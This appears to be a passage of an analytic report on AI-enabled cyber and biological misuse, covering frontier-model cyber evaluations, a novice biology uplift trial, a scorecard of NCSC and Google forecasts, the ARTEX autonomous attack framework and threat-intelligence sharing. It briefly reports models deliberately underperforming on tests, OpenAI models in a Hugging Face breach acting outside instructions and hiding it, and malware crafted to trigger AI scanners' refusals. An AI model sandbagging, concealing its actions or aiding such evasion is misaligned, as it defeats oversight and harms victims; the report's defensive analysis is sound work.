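By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in a 50-challenge set built on the same framework, and Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. These results aren't directly comparable with the single hard challenge that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved, because Google now gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would solve a challenge about 18% of the time in 10 attempts and 98% of the time in 200. Allowing repeated attempts is a sensible way to test for danger, since attackers can also try repeatedly, but it makes progress look faster than it was.

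Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 new ones, each a realistic attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but hadn't reached the critical level, at which a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work in a real espionage campaign. Claude and Gemini may have differed in ability, but their tasks also differed. Google's challenges required Gemini to finish alone, whereas the spies approved each stage and checked Claude's work for mistakes. A model that fails at the third of five stages scores zero on an end-to-end test, yet it may be very useful to an attacker who can do that stage himself. Companies therefore need to test people working with a model as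 well as the model alone.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, a model it hadn't released. A model is Critical if, with no human help beyond a broad goal, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Earlier OpenAI models had reached only the High level.

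OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring for risky actions, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. The public learned of the risk within a day, before any outside offender could use the model, whereas Anthropic had taken two months to publish the espionage case. But "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra had the ability, and OpenAI's warning didn't identify a likely attacker, target or date.

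Companies can also use the time before release to strengthen defences. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the offensive abilities of its most capable model before the wider public gets access, so that it can design safeguards first. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as pointing towards models that find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google did something similar in October 2026 by giving Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first.

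A head start is valuable only if defenders can use it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models take six months to a year to catch up. If a company fixes 15% of its open flaws each month, the typical rate cited in the EPSS research, it would fix about 62% of the flaws that a new model found on the first day within six months, and about 86% within a year. The true figures would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes that every flaw has a fix and that no new ones turn up. Companies could use the time better by fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

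Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* now also includes "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. Testing has also become harder because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check for this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

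### An experiment in place of cases

Cyber misuse has produced thousands of examples to base tests on, but Anthropic's September 2026 report has only five biology cases, and none involves a novice trying to make a known pathogen. Where cases are this rare, researchers can instead ask ordinary people to attempt a harmless version of the task and measure whether AI helps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without instruction on tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the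 internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers turned off.

The trial's main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish, though it seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of them.

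Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models also gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices would have had difficulty recognizing these errors.

The trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that, with the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12.4%. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

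In a related survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They expected the work to be easier than it was and AI to help more than it seemed to. This is a reason to be careful with threat models that rest mainly on expert judgement.

The results apply only to the models of mid-2025. Most participants' work was done before GPT-5 was released on 7 August, and the paper appeared 180 days after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to models with additional software and tools. They also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. The trial is good evidence that strong scores on biology questions did not translate into finished laboratory work for novices at that time, but it provides little evidence about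 what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it considered early results from what appears to be the same trial, although the participants had used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results will keep lagging behind new models if trials take months and new models appear sooner. Companies could shorten the delay by running smaller trials that measure intermediate steps, since many more participants reach those than finish. A smaller trial could show whether a new model had removed a particular obstacle, but not whether novices could complete the whole task.

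### Capability without intent

Capability tests don't show that anyone wants to cause harm. Most people who could misuse a model never will, and offenders often ignore what a model does best. Members of criminal forums mostly used language models for spam and fraud, even as the models became good at finding software flaws. Critics can therefore reasonably object that the tests exaggerate the threat. A company that restricted every dangerous ability would also take useful tools from defenders and researchers.

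Waiting for evidence of intent has a serious drawback, though, because the evidence usually comes from someone who is already using the model, as in nearly all the case reports. If the model is open-weight, the company may never see the evidence, and by the time investigators find it on a victim's computer, nobody can withdraw the model.

How long a company can safely wait before restricting a new ability depends on what it could still do later. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will use the ability for a major attack causing $500 million in damage, so the expected damage is $10 million, and restricting the ability costs $4 million. If the company is about to release an open-weight model and the restriction would prevent the attack, the restriction is worth its cost. If the model stays on the company's own servers and monitoring would prevent 80% of the damage, adding the restriction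 would save only another $2 million, so monitoring alone is better. The decision can therefore differ even when the ability and the offenders are the same. These figures are invented, and the 2% is the hardest to estimate.

Google's revised framework goes some way towards including likely harm, giving more weight to the additional damage a model would cause in the real world and less to capability in isolation. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised threshold, which Google says better reflects real-world harm. That may well be right, but it also means that a change in assumptions can end an alert without any fall in what the models can do. Companies should therefore publish results under both the old and new rules whenever they make such a change.

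## Published predictions compared with what happened

Companies rarely publish the predictions from their threat models in a form outsiders can check. Government agencies and security firms do publish forecasts about AI and cyberattacks, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is separate from the Dutch one that worked with TNO, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024, covering the following two years. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Google publishes a forecast every November, and Greenberg (2025) summarised the one for 2026 in *Preparing for Threats to Come*.

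### Rules for checking a prediction

People remember the predictions that came true, so it helps to fix the rules before looking at the results. For each prediction, a checker should record:

1. the exact wording, from the forecaster and not from a news story;
2. the date of publication;
3. the period it covers;
4. whether anyone can judge it;
5. what happened;
6. the lead time, from publication to the first known harm.

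A prediction is judgeable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true.

Some correct predictions gave no advance warning because they described misuse that was already happening. In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that criminals were already using AI for target research, phishing and coding, and that this would almost certainly continue, which it did.

### The Brier score

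The Brier score, which Jacobs and colleagues used to check EPSS, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The NCSC states its judgements in words such as "unlikely", which UK government analysts tie to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, and "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%. Using the middle of each range, a checker could try to score two of the NCSC's predictions from May 2025:

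| Prediction | Probability | Score if it happened | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will help skilled attackers find and exploit unknown flaws | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Attackers will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If only the flaw-finding prediction comes true, the NCSC scores an excellent 0.06. If both events happen, it scores 0.26, slightly worse than if it had given each event a 50% chance. Which score applies depends entirely on what counts as "fully automated", which the NCSC didn't define.

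Most intelligence assessments are harder to score than this. Google's forecast gives no probabilities. Many of the NCSC's statements, such as its judgement that AI would "heighten the impact" of attacks, give a probability but no definite event. There are also too few assessments to judge accuracy well. Events that a good forecaster calls unlikely should still happen about three times in ten, so one such event is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

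Easy predictions can also hide a bad one. Suppose an agency gives a 97% probability to each of ten trends already under way and 30% to one important new danger, and all eleven happen. Its Brier score is about 0.05, which looks very good, although the agency was wrong about the only thing its readers didn't already know.

### Google's record of outcomes

The most regular record to check the forecasts against comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which has published reports on attackers' use of AI since January 2025. The reports draw on Gemini's logs, Mandiant's investigations and Google's own research.

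| Published | Main development |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Attackers used Gemini to work faster but gained no new abilities |
| November 2025 | Malware that queries a language model appeared in live operations |
| February 2026 | Outsiders tried to copy Gemini by training other models on its answers |
| May 2026 | Criminals had an exploit for an unknown flaw, probably made with a model's help |
| September 2026 | An attacker built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours |
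| November 2026 | Attackers used AI frameworks that carry out several stages of an attack |

Google's series of reports shows attackers handing more of the work to AI, but it doesn't measure the trend consistently, because Google reports whatever seems new. Google also sells AI security products, and it promoted one of them alongside the November 2026 report.

The reports also lag behind events. The one published on 8 September 2026 covered activity from April to June. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) says Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Attackers had been using ARTEX, a framework that automates most of an intrusion, since at least August. Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" ten weeks after the report was published.

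### What the NCSC got right

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would highly likely help skilled attackers discover and exploit zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet. A year later, Google reported that criminals had such an exploit for a popular administration tool. The prediction was a good one because nobody had publicly caught attackers doing this when the NCSC made it.

The NCSC's prediction was about attackers who can adapt AI models or build their own. Google doesn't know which model the criminals used, so it's unclear whether they fit that description.

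The lead time is also uncertain. SC Media notes that it is unclear when the criminals made the exploit. They may have had it for months, and others may have made one earlier. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". The prediction therefore gave at most 12 months' warning of this exploit, the time between the prediction and Google's report. Google may have stopped the attack, so there may be no date of harm to measure the lead time against.

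The NCSC also expected AI to make known flaws easier to exploit. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how the North Korean hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test the code that exploits them. Google considered this impractical without AI. The NCSC had predicted more attacks, but this case doesn't show how many more followed.

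The misuse of ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, is the clearest match between a prediction and later events. The NCSC had predicted that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards of AI models and AI penetration testing tools, then offer the results as a service, and that more attackers would gain access to such tools. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice about the framework. A developer released ARTEX for free in July 2026, saying it was for authorised tests, and attackers were using it by August. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service gave access to more than 2,250 other organisations. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a paid version remained available.

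The NCSC's warning came about 15 months before these attacks. It was wrong about one detail, since the attackers didn't need skilled criminals to adapt the tool for them. But a defender who took it seriously would have expected criminals to get new AI testing tools soon, and would have watched for the tools' traffic.

The NCSC also made the useful prediction that attackers would almost certainly exploit the AI systems that companies were connecting to their own data. QUIETVAULT, the malware that uses AI tools already installed on a victim's computer, was in use within six months. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, software that many companies use to connect to language models. The NCSC had noted that the necessary techniques already worked, so it only had to predict that attackers would use them.

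### Where the NCSC underestimated automation

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment includes a table of how much it expected AI to help three classes of attacker with five kinds of task by early 2026. The NCSC expected AI to help most with phishing and other deception by unskilled attackers. This prediction was right, though WormGPT's seller had been advertising such help since 2023.

For lateral movement, it predicted "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for the least skilled. By June 2025, an extortionist working alone was using Claude Code inside victims' networks. In September, the Chinese espionage group had Claude collect passwords and work out which systems they gave access to. Both cases fell within the two years the prediction covered.

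Only 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned had used AI for lateral movement, so the NCSC's "minimal" was roughly accurate for the typical attacker. It was poor advice about the worst case, because the few who did use AI this way were among the most dangerous.

The reasoning behind the table was also mistaken. The NCSC expected sophisticated uses to require good training data and AI expertise, and wrote that only attackers with these resources would benefit before the end of 2025. It suggested, for example, that states might train a model on their collections of malware. The espionage group instead built software around a commercial model, which requires programming skill but no malware collection.

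The NCSC misjudged how general-purpose models would develop, and more intelligence about attackers might not have prevented this mistake. In January 2024, no attacker was known to be running intrusions with a coding agent, so there was no intelligence on this to collect. The NCSC had said that it assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI", and that there was a realistic possibility that training data and expertise would become less important over time. These caveats were sensible, but they didn't include a date that readers could plan around.

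The NCSC did get one date right, judging the more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. None of the known cases contradicts that.

### Whether ARTEX counts as fully automated

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Many observers agreed for some time afterwards. In December 2025, a month after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Axios wrote that fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach because attackers needed special tools, human operators or jailbreaks.

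By late 2026, the prediction looked much weaker. A user of the tool ARTEX enters a target and an objective. A planning agent then divides the work among other agents, which look for exposed files, test login pages and try to reach restricted data. If a security system blocks them, they change their internet address and try again (Kidwai, *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, 2026). The FBI found that some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live, publicly accessible copies of the tool, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

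The verdict depends on three of the NCSC's words:

- **"Fully."** A person still chooses the target. If that counts as involvement, almost no attack will ever be fully automated.
- **"End-to-end."** The six-hour theft of login details wouldn't qualify, because the attacker had broken into a company's cloud systems before assembling the AI framework that did the rest. Some ARTEX attacks probably would, and so would JadePuffer, the ransomware operation run by a language model.
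- **"Advanced."** ARTEX does best against neglected systems and produces a lot of suspicious traffic. Hultquist said the attacks used no "groundbreaking methods", according to Mancini (2026), in *Google*, a news story for The Hill.

Google's terms are also unclear. Google said attackers' frameworks could study a software update, work out which flaw it fixed and build an attack "all without human involvement". But it placed the threat at "Stage 5", which it defined as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator.

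The NCSC's prediction about skilled people is probably wrong, though the period it covers hasn't ended. The FBI describes ARTEX as letting people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. If that is accurate, the NCSC was wrong on the point that mattered most to defenders, because it affects how many people can attack them. However, the FBI's notice doesn't show how skilled the known attackers were.

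### Predictions that can't fail

Google says it based its forecast on trends it can already see rather than on a "crystal ball", which makes the forecast hard to get wrong. It expected attackers' use of AI to go from the exception to the norm in 2026. In September 2026, Hultquist said the working assumption was that every attacker now used AI in some way. But Google never set a threshold for "the norm", and the NCSC had already written in January 2024 that every type of attacker was using AI to some degree.

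Google also predicted a significant rise in targeted attacks on companies' AI systems. This is probably right, and TeamPCP's campaign fits it well, but there is no count for 2025 to compare with one for 2026. A third prediction concerned scam calls in which attackers clone the voices of executives or IT staff. Google's May 2026 report describes voice cloning, but in a pro-Russian campaign that imitated journalists rather than in scam calls.

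Google's forecast was probably too cautious about autonomous attacks. Greenberg's summary discusses AI agents as tools for defenders and as something companies will have to manage, but it doesn't mention attackers using agents to run whole intrusions. Nine days after Google published the forecast, Anthropic disclosed that a group had done this in September. Anthropic's private knowledge of the attack could have improved Google's forecast.

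The NCSC's main judgement in January 2024 was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. Later that year, the NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase both. The judgement may well be correct, but the NCSC was assessing its own forecast. To check it, an outsider would need to know how many attacks there would have been without AI.

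The NCSC had suggested that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. These are poor indicators because all three can rise for other reasons. Kidwai reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight a year earlier. AI may have helped attackers find them, but investigators may also have become better at noticing them.

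The NCSC's May 2025 assessment warns that "technical surprise is likely". This is good advice, but it is too general to count as a prediction of any particular surprise that followed.

### Experts without threat intelligence

Other experts made predictions without access to classified reports or company logs. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They expected AI to remove much of the trade-off between an attack's scale and effectiveness, because software could do work that had needed a skilled person for each victim. Their examples were personalised phishing, imitated voices, automated hacking and attacks on AI systems themselves.

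All of these now appear in Google's reports. Brundage and colleagues' list of dangers holds up at least as well as the NCSC's 2024 table, though it is six years older. But they gave no probabilities or dates for particular attacks. Few defenders could have justified spending money in 2018 on automated hacking by a language model, which became a serious problem about seven years later.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, bring in more people who produce it for hire, and make it more persuasive and harder to detect. They expected detection to be harder partly because propagandists would no longer need to post the same text repeatedly.

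The expectation about cost and hired propagandists was right, and the French advertising agency behind the fake news network is a clear example. The evidence on persuasion is much weaker. Google reported in May 2026 that AI had given influence operations no breakthrough capability, and most of the campaigns that Anthropic rated had reached few people. Some propagandists, such as the International Burke Institute, also kept copying text.

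Goldstein and colleagues also considered chatbots that would win people over in personal conversations. The method was later used on a large scale, but on dating apps, where AI personas deceived people for money. The researchers had anticipated the method but not who would find it profitable.

The NCSC's 2025 assessment left out influence operations, so its predictions can't be compared with Goldstein's on this subject. Experts and intelligence agencies also overlap somewhat, which makes any comparison between them imperfect. Some of Goldstein's co-authors had investigated real influence campaigns, and the NCSC uses academic research alongside classified intelligence.

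### Misuse missing from the forecasts

Some of the most important developments of 2026 appear in neither the NCSC's assessments nor Greenberg's summary.

Attackers began stealing access to AI models and to the computers that run them. Some used customers' access keys, as in Anthropic's cases. Google found that a suspected Chinese group had installed open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. In April 2026, another attacker used a stolen access token to rent powerful processors at a victim's expense. The NCSC had warned in 2025 that poorly managed AI systems could expose login details, but it described this only as a danger to those systems and their users.

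Criminals also began stealing AI models. Mandiant investigated several cases in which extortionists took models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group stole a healthcare company's drug research and AI model and threatened to publish both.

Some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the attackers wanted to trigger the safeguards in AI security scanners, so that the scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code. The Dutch researchers at TNO had expected misleading input to AI models in general, but this specific version would have been hard to predict.

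Mancini also mentions a July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models acted outside their instructions and hid what they had done. No malicious user was behind the breach, so it doesn't belong in a record of misuse, and offender profiles and forum monitoring could not have warned of it.

### The scorecard

The table gives verdicts as of December 2026.

| Prediction or event | Forecaster and date | Verdict | Lead time |
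|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps skilled attackers find zero-days | NCSC, May 2025 | Hit | At most 12 months; no known harm |
| AI hacking tools reach more attackers | NCSC, May 2025 | Hit | About 15 months |
| Attackers exploit companies' AI systems | NCSC, May 2025 | Hit | At most 6 months |
| No more advanced uses before 2025 | NCSC, January 2024 | Hit, as far as anyone knows | Not applicable |
| Deception gains most from AI | NCSC, January 2024 | Hit, but already happening | None |
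| Hired propagandists use language models | Goldstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Hit | At most 2.5 years before the French network |
| Little or no help with lateral movement | NCSC, January 2024 | Miss | None |
| Sophisticated use requires good training data | NCSC, January 2024 | Miss | None |
| No fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | NCSC, May 2025 | Probable miss; period still open | None |
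| AI makes propaganda more persuasive | Goldstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Little sign so far | None |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | NCSC, January 2024 | Unjudgeable | Unknown |
| Using AI becomes the norm for attackers | Google, November 2025 | Unjudgeable | Unknown |
| Attacks on companies' AI systems rise | Google, November 2025 | Unjudgeable, probably right | Unknown |
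| Voice cloning in scam calls increases | Google, November 2025 | Unjudgeable | Unknown |
| AI automates hacking | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Right, but undated | About 7 years |
| Theft of AI keys and computing power | Neither NCSC nor Google | Missed | None |
| Theft of AI models for extortion | Neither NCSC nor Google | Missed | None |
| Weapons requests that blind AI scanners | Neither NCSC nor Google | Missed | None |

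The NCSC and Google made many other statements, and a different selection would give different totals, so the number of hits can't be treated as a hit rate. The direction of the errors is more informative. In its two misses and one probable miss, the NCSC underestimated how soon attackers would be able to hand difficult work to AI.

### Extrapolating from what models can do

A much easier way to forecast misuse is to assume that models will keep improving at the same rate and that attackers will use whatever capabilities the models have.

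The improvement in models has been fairly predictable. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) cites a forecast from early 2025. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored about 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos reached 93% soon afterwards. Meserole represents an industry with an interest in showing that its progress is predictable, but the forecast was specific enough to be proven wrong, and it was within about seven points of both scores.

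Hacking ability has been harder to extrapolate. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models, measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete alone. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the later one by 5.9. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

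Simple extrapolation also produced predictions that were too low. But AISI could see its error within three months because it had a number to compare with each new model, whereas the NCSC took 15 months to replace its January 2024 assessment.

Extrapolating from public results would have predicted criminals' use of AI to find zero-days about as well as the NCSC did. Meserole lists the public signs that AI could find them. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in the database software SQLite during a US government competition. By June 2025, researchers at Berkeley had found 15 zero-days using models anyone could pay for, and by August Google's own system had found about 20. Someone who had read only these results could reasonably have expected criminals to do the same within a year. Google reported the first case the following May.

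Nobody outside the NCSC can tell how much of its own prediction came from secret intelligence and how much from results like these.

Extrapolation might have predicted automation better. Someone who assumed in May 2025 that AI agents would keep improving would probably have given fully automated attacks more than a 30% chance by 2027. But this is a judgment made in hindsight, and a fair comparison would need a forecast recorded at the time, with a probability and a definition of "fully automated".

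Knowledge of attackers helped most in predicting how they would get their tools. Analysts had watched criminals use software made for legitimate security testers, such as Cobalt Strike, for years. They had good reason to expect this to happen again, and it did with ARTEX. A model's rising score on a hacking test would not have suggested it.

In a June 2026 study of banned accounts, Anthropic predicted that scaffolding would distinguish the most dangerous attackers. ARTEX appeared a month later and showed how much scaffolding matters. But because ARTEX was free, a novice could soon have much the same scaffolding as an expert. Scaffolding would then have become less and less useful to analysts for identifying the most capable attackers.

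### A fairer test

Hindsight affects every verdict in the scorecard. In May 2025, the NCSC's sentence about penetration testing tools was one among dozens, and nothing marked it as more important than the others. It looks like a precise warning now that people know about ARTEX. Similarly, the public signs about zero-days look clear only because criminals later did what they suggested, and nobody lists the research results that attackers ignored.

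One safeguard is to have people judge each prediction without knowing who made it. Another is to specify in advance what would count as a failure, but this isn't possible for many of the statements in these forecasts.

A better test would have two teams estimate the probabilities of the same future events, perhaps 50 of them. One team would have provider logs, forum posts and incident reports, while the other would see only published tests of what models can do. One event might be "By 31 December 2027, at least two incident response firms will have confirmed the same data theft in which nobody intervened after choosing the target." Independent judges would decide whether each event had happened, and the team with the lower Brier score would have predicted better.

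If the team with the intelligence didn't win, its sources would still be useful for finding accounts to ban and victims to notify. But a company wouldn't need to pay to collect those sources just to predict what attackers would do next year.

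## Sharing indicators and the risk of helping offenders

An offender caught by one AI company may already have an account with another. If the first company shares what it knows, the second can act before the offender does harm there, and neither has to forecast anything. This has worked at least once, when findings from Google and a security firm let Anthropic ban North Korean accounts before they sent a prompt.

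The same information can help offenders if they see it, because it shows them what to change.

### From a ban at one company to a check at another

After banning an account, an AI company can share several kinds of information about it:

| Information | Example | What another AI company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The email address used to register | Search for accounts with the same address |
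| Infrastructure | The internet address the user connected from, or a domain that received stolen files | Search its logs for either |
| File fingerprints | The fingerprint of malware that a model helped write | Search for the file among users' uploads |
| Prompt patterns | Instructions that the user sends again and again | Search for the same instructions |
| Techniques | Splitting an attack into small tasks for separate agents | Build filters that detect the behaviour |

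Prompt patterns can be distinctive. According to Anthropic, the operator of the French fake news network asked Claude in every prompt for the same output structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. A company that found the same template in its own logs would have good reason to suspect the same operator. If an offender runs an open-weight model privately, however, there is no account for companies to share.

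Suppose a company bans an intruder who used its coding agent to steal login tokens, and its logs contain the internet address he connected from. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, reviewed 123 papers and surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations to find out how defenders turn such a trace into something they can share. The work has four steps:

1. Analysts take the address from the logs and separate it from the addresses of victims and ordinary services that also appear there.
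2. They add context, such as the dates of the activity and the matching ATT&CK technique.
3. They remove anything that could identify the victim or an innocent user.
4. They convert the record into a standard format, such as STIX, and send it to the second company.

The second company searches the past 30 days of its own logs and finds three accounts that used the address. One belongs to a student who happens to use the same VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through one address. Another belongs to a business whose access key the intruder has stolen, so the company should warn the business and replace the key. The third is four days old, and its user has only asked for help setting up a server. The address alone wouldn't justify a ban, but it is a good reason to read the user's next requests. If the user asks for help with stolen tokens two days later, the company can stop them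 immediately.

Analysts do most of this work by hand. Of the 18 practitioners, 17 named the risk of exposing sensitive information as a challenge, and 13 named separating malicious traces from ordinary activity. Vasan and colleagues also cite a finding that 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence.

### Overlap, coverage and delay in ordinary feeds

Security teams have exchanged indicators for decades, often through feeds, which are continually updated lists of suspicious addresses or files. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints over nearly eight months.

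The feeds overlapped little. Among those listing computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. For spam, malware and two other categories, the figure was over 97%. The same address feeds had shown much the same pattern two years earlier.

Li and colleagues measured coverage with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them in a few minutes is almost certainly scanning. In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanners. The nine scanning feeds together listed about 425,000 addresses, 85% of which also appeared in the telescope's records. The feeds were therefore mostly accurate, but they included fewer than 2% of the scanners the telescope recorded, and only about 10% of the more active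 ones.

Most of these feeds listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and one took almost nine days. Some feeds also contained addresses that nobody would want to block, including those of GitHub and Dropbox.

Two leading vendors of paid intelligence listed mostly different indicators for the same hacking groups, even though leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the two vendors' indicators, obtained through an organisation that subscribed to both. For 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file fingerprints. When both vendors did list an indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first, though this average is based on only 44 indicators.

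A low overlap suggests that each vendor misses most of what a group does. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 domains for the same group and have 77 in common, or 4% of the combined list. If they found the domains independently, the group probably has about 13,000, and each vendor has found about 8% of them. The vendors may have found a larger share if they look in different places, because their lists would then overlap little even if each covered its own area well.

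AI companies could expect something similar. Each probably catches offenders the others miss, so they would learn from sharing indicators. But most shared indicators would match nothing in the recipient's logs.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who use paid intelligence. These professionals worried less about missing threats than about wasting analysts' time, and they valued small, carefully chosen feeds. One, at an oil and gas company, said a network of companies in the same industry often warned him sooner than his paid providers did. That is only one person's experience, but it is encouraging for AI companies that want to share intelligence directly with one another. It is less clear whether shared data prevents attacks. Jin, Kim and colleagues point out in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that few studies have examined its effectiveness.

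### The Pyramid of Pain

Indicators also differ in how long they remain useful. In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant published a report containing long lists of technical traces of a Chinese hacking group. The security analyst David Bianco noticed that defenders were searching for the group's domains but paying little attention to an appendix on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), he ranked indicators by how much trouble detecting and blocking them causes an attacker.

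File fingerprints are at the bottom, and they change completely if the attacker alters a single bit of the file. Internet addresses are almost as easy to replace. A new domain takes slightly more work, because the attacker has to register it, pay for it and host it. The next level up consists of traces that a tool leaves on a network or computer, such as an odd spelling in the name it sends when it contacts a website. The attacker has to work out which trace exposed the tool and then remove it. If defenders can recognise the tool however he alters it, he has to find or write another and learn to use it.

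Techniques are at the top. A defender who can detect the reuse of stolen passwords doesn't need to know which program the attacker used to steal them, so the attacker has to learn a new way of working or give up.

Bianco based the ranking on experience and did not measure the effort involved. It has lasted well, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a MITRE method, based on the same idea, for building detections that are harder to evade. But the ranking assumes that a person has to make the changes.

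### Malware that agents rebuilt

The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report gave much of that work to AI agents. The group's tools included two families of Windows malware, a phishing platform and software for attacking phones. Agents monitored whether security products detected the malware. When a product did, they modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

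| Level of the pyramid | What the attacker traditionally has to do | What the group's agents did |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Make any change to the file | Rebuilt the malware |
| Internet address | Move to another server | Set up new hosting |
| Domain name | Register, pay for and host a new one | Chose and registered domains |
| Traces on a network or computer | Find what gave the tool away and fix it | Identified and changed the traces that products detected |
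| Tool | Find or write another and learn to use it | Reworked existing tools as needed |
| Technique | Learn a new way of working | No automatic change reported |

Suppose each version of a group's malware works for ten days before defenders detect it and share its fingerprint. If a programmer needs five days to rebuild it, the group has no working malware for a third of the time. That share falls to less than half a percent if AI agents can rebuild it in an hour.

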